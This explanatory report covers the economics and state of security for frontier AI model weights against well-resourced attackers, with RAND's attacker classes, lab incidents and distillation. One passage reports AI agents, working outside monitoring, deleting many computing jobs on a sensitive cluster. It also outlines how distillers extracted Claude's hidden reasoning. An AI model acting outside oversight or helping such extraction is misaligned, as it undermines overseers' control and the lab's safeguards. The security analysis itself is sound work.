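# The Economics of Protecting AI Model Weights from Well-Resourced Attackers

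## What are model weights, and who might steal them?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A developer first chooses the architecture, which is the structure of calculations applied to every input. Training then runs vast amounts of text and other data through these calculations and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs become useful. The weights are saved in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, given enough computing power.

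Some developers publish their model weights for anyone to download, so those weights no longer need protection from theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) private and sell access to the models' outputs. Whether they can keep those weights from a foreign intelligence service depends partly on technology. It also depends on how much a strong defence costs and how much of the damage from a theft the company itself would bear.

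### A costly file that is cheap to run

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI risks and safeguards. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's company-wide spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A thief who copies the weights benefits from all of this work, including the failed experiments, without paying for it.

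According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues that much later work builds on, a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is a small amount of information that many engineers have to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 words. Serving millions of users would take a great many chips, but a thief with narrower aims would not need as many.

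The developer also loses control of a stolen model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many of the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy. Nobody can recall a file once it has spread. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, citing press accounts of leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

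### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Labs have other secrets worth stealing, above all the techniques they use to train models. Weights are easier to protect than those techniques, mainly because of their size. RAND assumed that a frontier model takes up terabytes, far too much for anyone to memorize. Most staff who work with a model also need only its outputs, so a company can require them to use software that runs the model for them and makes the weights difficult to copy.

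Unlike weights, the techniques used to build a model are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from RAND. Experts at the workshop held for the paper thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research. A stolen technique can improve every later model the thief builds, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to build one. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that went into them.

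The large size of a weights file helps protect it only if something limits how fast data can leave. For example, a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send at ten gigabits per second, but about three months at one megabit per second. A lab cannot take the model offline, because paying customers expect to use it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to lengthen covert exfiltration (copying data out without permission) from minutes and hours to days and years.

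### Five classes of attacker

Calling model weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. RAND classifies attackers by operational capacity (OC), roughly the resources available for a single operation, and pairs each class with a security level (SL) that should stop it.

| Attacker class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical members | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
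| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
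| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

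Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The budgets cover one operation and exclude what the attacker already owns, which matters most for the highest classes. An OC4 budget is only ten times an OC3 budget, but an OC4 attacker also has a state behind it, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a lab that worries about states has to plan for their routine operations as well as exceptional campaigns.

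Insiders, meaning people who misuse legitimate access, are hard to place on RAND's scale. A senior researcher acting alone has almost none of a criminal syndicate's resources but may already be past most of the security controls. RAND puts both in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though it acknowledges that the measures overlap only partly.

The wording of the security levels becomes more tentative towards the top. A system at SL3 or SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level is meant to stop, or most of them, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND lists benchmark measures for each level but stresses that they are not a compliance standard. Others have since begun to write one for the top level, called the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). EconoTimes, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State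 Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that put both companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale.

### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND based the levels on a list of 38 attack routes in nine categories, which it compiled from published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Of these experts, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry and two were experts on insider threats. The researchers included a route if they found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

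The experts then judged how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, revised the estimates over several rounds and debated them in workshops. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 percent. The table below shows one route from each category, with the scores RAND published in 2024.

| Category | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
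|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Finding and using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in the access system's own code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
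| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching a network cut off from the internet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access | Getting past door and badge controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain | Tampering with services or equipment the lab uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

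No route on the full list scores 5 for the two weakest classes of attacker, but two score 5 for OC3, nine for OC4 and twenty for OC5. Nine routes score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one class of state attacker. (RAND's text gives this count as eight in one place and about a dozen in another.) A lab that has shut out criminals may therefore have done nothing about some of the methods a state could use.

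Each number in the table is the chance that one step succeeds, assuming that step brings the attacker closer to the weights. A real theft usually takes several steps. The hypothetical target is an average technology company at SL1, so an attack on a better-defended lab should be less likely to succeed than the table suggests. But each number applies to a single attempt, and an attacker can try again.

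The scores are also informed opinion. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a true average, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, especially about access to zero-days at scale and about side-channel attacks, which pick up secrets from signals that equipment gives off. The experts' training seems to explain some of the disagreement. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked about physical protections for research secrets, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the advanced ones were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential.

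The evidence is thinnest for the attackers who matter most here. RAND thinks its scores for them could well be too low, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a fair argument, though outsiders cannot check it. The ranking of attackers looks solid, but the exact scores in the last two columns deserve much less trust.

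### Who has a reason to pay for protection

General cybersecurity frameworks have moved away from fixed levels of protection and now let each organisation decide how much it needs. RAND considers this reasonable when an organisation is mainly responsible for its own economic well-being, but a problem when a breach would hurt society at large. This concern is an old one in security economics, the study of how incentives shape the protection of computer systems. In a later history, *Security Economics*, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson recalled that many people date the field from a paper he gave in December 2001.

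*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) opens with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security than the European banks but suffered much less fraud.

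The comparison alone cannot establish that the burden of proof caused the difference, because the countries differ in other ways too. It does rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that American banks bought more protection. Anderson concluded that American banks spent their money better because they bore the losses, and that problems are generally likely when the people able to protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. He and the security technologist Bruce Schneier returned to the British and Dutch cases in *Economics of Information Security* (2005), where they blamed poor regulation for letting banks pass the cost of fraud on to their customers.

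Economists call a cost that falls on people other than those who made the decision an externality. Anderson borrowed the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might happily pay $100 for software to protect the machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. When model weights are stolen, the private loss is what the lab loses, mostly revenue and its lead over competitors. The social loss is the lab's loss plus everyone else's, including any harm that the thief or later recipients do with the model. A lab that counts only its private loss tends to buy too little security, a shortfall that economists have modelled formally. The British banks are an imperfect parallel, because they could push most of the cost of fraud onto customers, whereas theft could endanger an AI developer's whole business.

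The other basic idea is hidden information, where one side of a deal knows something about quality that the other cannot see. Anderson explains it with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Half the cars are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers therefore offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car sells at that price, so only bad cars come to market, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000.

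Security is similarly hard to judge from outside. A customer or government can't easily tell which of two AI labs guards its weights better, so the lab that spends more on security may get no credit for it. Inspection is the usual remedy, but Anderson warned that it depends on who hires the inspector. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor paid for the evaluation, so it had an incentive to choose the evaluator that would ask the fewest questions.

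## How well are frontier weights protected today?

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing security reviews of both companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, a level too low to keep out a state. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and notes that Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper on the record that neither company fully meets even SL3, which she called "well below what you need" against a state like China.

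It is less clear who carried out the reviews. EconoTimes credits RAND only with writing the standards behind the ratings, but Anthropic named RAND as the reviewer when it objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because an outsider cannot see which employees can copy the weights, how long their access lasts or whether anyone responds to the alarms. A reviewer who cannot test these things may mark a lab down for lacking a control it has, or credit it for one that does not work.

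The objection weakens the broader finding much less, because Anthropic does not claim that it can stop a state. Other outside judgements also support that finding. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the risks of models that labs use internally, describes the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. In June 2024, The Washington Times reported a harsher view from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. After meeting insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, its researchers concluded that some top labs had very weak defences against espionage. None of these judgements comes with test results that an outsider could check, so they may all have the same gaps.

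### What Anthropic says about its own defences

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's 186-page second risk report, which the company published on 14 August 2026 and which covers events up to 15 July (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review from a cybersecurity angle, summarizes the report's appendix on the security of model weights. According to the review, Anthropic designed its current protections to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain several new zero-days are out of scope. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

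Anthropic's admission about itself is strong evidence, since the company gains little by advertising a weakness. Its claim about the rest of the industry is weaker evidence, because Anthropic presumably knows no more about OpenAI's or Google's internal systems than RAND knew about Anthropic's, and a company that falls short has an interest in saying that others do too.

The appendix lists ten controls. Several make stolen passwords less useful. Staff need hardware security keys and authorised devices, privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and the system rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations. Others restrict what an intruder can do once inside. Only approved software can run, barriers divide the network, cloud storage is limited to certain locations, and nobody can access the weights without a second person's approval. Central monitoring looks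 for unusual activity, and limits on outgoing bandwidth give it more time to catch a theft in progress.

These are sensible measures and should help a great deal against a criminal group with one stolen password. A state has more ways around them. It might find a flaw in the software that enforces the rules, tamper with equipment before the lab receives it, or recruit someone who can approve access. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the controls work in practice, because Anthropic attached caveats to at least six of the ten and redacted them without identifying which six. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an external review of the risk report. It had not done so for the August edition, as the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

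Anthropic also expects the job to get harder, for reasons that would apply to other labs as well:

- New computing capacity comes from many providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers another place to try.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so motivated attackers are becoming more sophisticated than the lab can reliably stop.
- Labs are closing off easier ways to misuse or copy their models, for example by checking customers more strictly and by making distillation (training another model on a model's outputs) less effective. With those routes closed, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

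Someone who steals a company's weights could gain capabilities that the company does not offer to the public. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public but limits Claude Mythos 5, which is better at cyberattacks when run without safeguards, to invited organisations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the two have identical weights. They differ in their classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anyone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model as well. The report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic does not plan to release. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but its weights remain on the company's systems, where a thief could try to steal them.

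### The footnote about insiders

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, which is a different standard from RAND's SL3. Anthropic wrote ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Its security aim, according to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), is to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

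In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the meaning of "most attackers" in its ASL-3 security standard. The standard is part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's capabilities to required safeguards. Until then, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the standard. On 14 May Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude any insider who is either sophisticated or state-compromised, which it described as a minor revision in the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2023). In the same month it put ASL-3 into force for the first time, for Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic, 2025).

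One complaint was about the timing. A safety policy is supposed to bind a company when compliance becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic had narrowed the standard just as it was about to apply. In his review of the August 2026 report, thezvi argued more generally that the bar for changing such rules should be much higher than it is, especially when an event is about to trigger them. He accepted that a company must sometimes be able to relax its rules, because otherwise it would never dare to write strict ones.

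Critics also objected to how many people might count as sophisticated insiders under the new wording. Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centres, and one critic argued that this gives those companies authorised access to the weights. If so, their chief executives would count as sophisticated insiders, and the standard would not cover theft by a business partner that is also a competitor. A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the company would still treat such a theft as a security incident, and that the standard still covered theft by partner organisations' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights.

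The reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because calling something an incident afterwards is different from promising to prevent it. Still, if Anthropic could not stop a skilled insider in May 2025, the narrower standard was at least more honest than the broader one. In practice, ASL-3 commits Anthropic to less protection against insiders than its name might suggest to someone who knows RAND's scale. An SL3 system should stop a senior researcher acting alone, but Anthropic's standard appears not to cover many such researchers.

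### What the companies have promised

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy again in February 2026. The new version requires the company to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which now includes its security goals. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that this left almost no meaningful commitments about when the company may release a model. Anthropic has to make a good argument that a release is safe, but it also decides whether the argument is good enough.

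As of 19 October 2026, the main security goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, to harden the company's internal systems against attempts to steal or tamper with models. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is starting to build its own. It has redacted parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, which is reasonable but will make it hard for outsiders to judge whether it has met the target. Anthropic also says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

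Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. Weights with those abilities would be worth far more to a state than today's. The deadline for the main hardening work comes some months later, although Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals by the time such a model exists.

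A more ambitious project tests how the company would work under extreme security. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, shows that the company first intended to finish an inventory of the necessary components, with rough costs and timelines, by 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on ordinary hardening, which it expected to do more for safety. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks, which have no open connection to the internet, would be feasible within one to two years.

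By October Anthropic had built prototype environments, tested workloads in them and begun using some of the controls regularly. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had not concentrated on the physical security that would go with them. Isolation is one of critics' main demands. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen said that better protection would require the companies to cut systems off from external networks, strengthen control over their suppliers and restrict employees' access.

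OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires security controls for models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability, and describes them by type, such as access management, encryption and outside audits. At the next level, "Critical", it requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards and security controls. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as updated in 2025, uses RAND's scale to recommend protection in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

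Google's version is easier to check in principle, because RAND has published what each level involves. It also shows that a company can consider SL2 adequate for a dangerous model, even though SL2 offers no assurance against a criminal syndicate, let alone a state.

### Lapses that have become public

Most publicly known security failures at frontier labs exposed something other than weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. Such messages can reveal research ideas, but the model's weights would be stored elsewhere.

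In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Anthropic says the contractors did not reach any weights or customer data.

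An intruder with a stolen key can use the model, but only by sending every request to the lab's own machines, where the lab can record it and revoke the key. Someone who has copied the weights needs nothing more from the lab. An intruder with a key can still do lasting damage by collecting enough answers to distil some of the model's abilities into another model. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in coding, cyberattack or biology skills.

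Anthropic had two other leaks in 2026. An error in a content system exposed unpublished material, and the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, became public. That code can show attackers and competitors how Anthropic builds its software, but it does not contain the model's weights.

In July 2026, the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking control of two employee accounts, according to Harjas (2026), *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*. With the help of Claude tools, it reached the company's internal code and submitted a harmless change to prove it had access. Harjas concludes that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. The incident supports this conclusion fairly well for research ideas and code, but for weights it shows only that an outsider could complete an early step. Hacktron did not demonstrate that it could get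 through the further controls around the weights or move a huge file out unnoticed. However, a state could spend much more time and money on those steps than a startup could.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true a year later. The incidents disclosed in 2026 involved access to models, code or documents, and the December coverage of the Financial Times story describes weight theft as a danger, not as something that has happened. Weights for Meta's Llama and a Mistral model leaked earlier, but in both cases the file reportedly came from someone who had received it with permission, so the leaks reveal little about how well a lab's defences would withstand a break-in.

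This record offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the lab's products keep working and customers notice nothing. A state that wants the model for its own use also has strong reason to keep the theft secret, since disclosure would prompt the lab to fix the vulnerability and its government to respond.

A lab might also fail to notice a theft. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human-feedback vendors, about 133 million exchanges, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The same setting also turned off the record of what those classifiers would have flagged, and nobody noticed for eleven months. In another case, AI agents working outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. Neither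 failure concerned the controls on weights, which may well be tighter, but they show that a leading lab can have large gaps in its records and may discover them only after something goes wrong. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of its critical development work by 1 January 2027, which implies that it did not have them when it set the goal.

Even a lab that notices a breach may not announce it. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI from a newspaper in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. That fits what RAND's interviewees said about the secrecy around the most advanced state attacks.

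A small calculation shows how much depends on the chance of a theft coming to light. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state stole a particular model's weights last year, and that such a theft would have had a 90 percent chance of becoming public by now. If no report has appeared, the probability of theft falls to about 1 percent:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

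If a theft had only a 20 percent chance of becoming public, the same silence lowers the estimate much less, to about 8 percent:

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.082

Any estimate of how often weights are stolen should depend on the type of thief. Criminals would probably try to sell stolen weights or demand a ransom, and an activist might publish them, as happened with Llama, which spread across the internet within days. Such thefts would be hard to hide, so the lack of reports is decent evidence that they are rare or have not happened. It is very weak evidence about theft by an intelligence service, which could run the model on its own computers for years without anyone outside finding out. Anthropic's current protections also leave that case out of scope.

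## What would a state gain by stealing them?

A state that stole a model's weights would gain that model's advantage over the best one it could get another way. China, the country that American labs and agencies worry about most, can use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Its companies can distil American models by training their own models on the answers those models give, or it can steal research ideas and build on them. The gain from stolen weights also shrinks over time as newer models appear.

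### How quickly free models catch up

The best free substitute is about three months behind the best public model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka compared scores on a general index of ability as of 3 December. The top open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

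Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). An intelligence service would probably care more about the cybersecurity gap than about the general index.

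All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Stolen weights could offer a longer lead than the figures suggest if American labs did so, but the Chinese state would have less to gain if Chinese labs did.

A simple calculation shows how much timing matters. The dollar figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a state would pay $100 million a month for the initial advantage of a stolen model over the best free one, and this advantage shrinks steadily to nothing over T months. The total gain is the area of a triangle:

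½ × $100 million × T

If the thief needs d months to copy the file and get it working, it keeps only a fraction of that gain:

(1 − d ÷ T)²

| Stolen model | Months until a free model matches it | Gain if the thief can use it at once | Gain after a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, for general work | 3 | $150 million | $17 million |
| Public model, for cyber operations | 6.5 | $325 million | $156 million |
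| Unreleased model, stolen four months before release, for general work | 7 | $350 million | $179 million |

The two-month delay removes almost nine-tenths of the gain in the first row but only about half in the other two. This is a good argument for limiting how fast data can leave a lab. If the file takes three months to send, a free model might catch up on general ability before the transfer finishes.

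Real gains would be less smooth than this. A state might need the better model for a single week-long operation. It might also use the model to discover something that stays valuable after the model is out of date, such as a serious software flaw.

### What distillation can deliver

Distillation lets a company imitate a model it cannot download. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). It later accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million.

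The two periods for Alibaba overlap, but at least 120 million exchanges were not in the first count. If most of them came after 5 June, Alibaba more than tripled its daily pace, and a public accusation did little to deter it. But some of them may be earlier traffic that Anthropic had traced by September.

Alibaba's operators made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Written reasoning is better training material than the answer alone because the imitating model can learn the intermediate steps. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. At its peak, the operation produced nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic also attributed over 23 million exchanges between May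 and July to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek.

The US government backed the general accusation in September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development times and reduced their costs.

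Some details in the advisory look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later, in August and September 2025. The broad accusation does not depend on these details, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each reported campaigns against their own models, though all three have a commercial interest in the matter.

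Outsiders cannot easily measure how much any one distillation campaign improved a model, as even Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an argument for sanctions, concedes. Most of the major open-weight releases on Raschka's chart, from Llama 3.1 in 2024 to Amazon Ergo this December, were two to six months behind at launch. Distillation may be keeping the Chinese models so close, but it has not put them ahead.

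Alibaba's campaign was probably cheap by the standards of AI development. At an assumed price of 10 cents per exchange, 151 million exchanges would cost about $15 million. Long software tasks cost more than short questions, so the average price could plausibly be from 2 to 50 cents, for a total of about $3 million to $76 million. Even the top of that range is under 2 percent of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024.

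Alibaba may have paid less than these prices. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, and the proxy services that sell access often use stolen cards and credentials. But the estimate covers only access to Claude, and Alibaba still needs the chips and staff to train its own model. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

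### What distillation cannot deliver

Stolen weights would contain everything the original model learned, while distillation produces only an imitation. A distilled model learns from a sample of the original's responses, so it can miss abilities that the sample does not show, and the result also depends on the new model's own size and training.

A lab can also make its model's responses less useful to a distiller. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, along with a coded reference that lets Anthropic's systems look up the full version later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and getting Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from editing the text that comes before Claude's reasoning, a common trick for exposing it. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise labs to subtly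 alter their responses to suspected distillers, which would leave a distiller unsure whether its training data is any good. A thief with the weights has none of these problems, and can even use the stolen model as a teacher for its own models, limited only by its supply of chips.

Outsiders can't distill unreleased models either, because distillation requires sending requests to the model. Anthropic has not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

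A distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards, so it may refuse very little, but those safeguards still limit what can be distilled from the original. Zhipu tried to distil the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and gave up when the safeguards degraded its attacks. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. Stealing Fable's weights would have let Zhipu run the model without its classifiers, which are separate from the weights.

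The protection is only partial, though. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over between fields.

### Stealing the know-how instead

Research ideas can be worth more than any single model to a state that can use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that stole the method before publication would not have had a model to run right away, but it could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

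Ideas also go out of date, since something better may replace them or another lab may discover them independently. Some give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, and a thief may not know in advance which kind it has.

Better methods matter especially to China because they reduce the need for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An October 2025 analysis by the Federal Reserve, which Just Security cites, gave the United States about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. At the historical rate, it would take about 19 months of progress in methods to make up for a gap that large:

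8 months × log₂(74 ÷ 14) ≈ 19 months

This is only a rough guide, because no lab uses a whole country's chips and methods may now improve faster or slower than they did before 2023. Still, it suggests that stealing one clever trick would not cancel the American advantage. A thief would need more than a year and a half's worth of secrets that its own researchers had not already worked out, and would have to keep stealing to stay level.

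A state with strong engineers and a fair number of chips might reasonably go after the ideas first, since they are harder to guard. A state without those resources would get much more from the weights, which work immediately, though it could still sell a stolen idea to someone better equipped.

### How far chips limit a thief

Anyone who steals weights needs chips to run them, but the number depends on the use. If 1,000 intelligence analysts each used a million tokens a day, they would use a billion tokens in total. This would cost about $5,000 a day at half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper figure RAND gave in 2024. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, which runs AI models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, more than 40,000 times as many. A shortage of chips would therefore constrain a company that wanted to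 sell a stolen model to the public far more than an agency that wanted to use it quietly. Large teams of AI agents searching for software flaws would fall somewhere in between.

The United States recently made it harder for Chinese companies to get access to advanced chips. They had been renting these chips in other countries and even carrying training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The rule also adds licence requirements for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote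 Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The rule will probably do little to stop an intelligence service from using stolen weights. Such a service would be unlikely to run them on a rented foreign server, where the owner might notice, and it could use chips that are already in China. Some of those chips are there illegally. A senior US official said in February that the government believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which are very fast and restricted.

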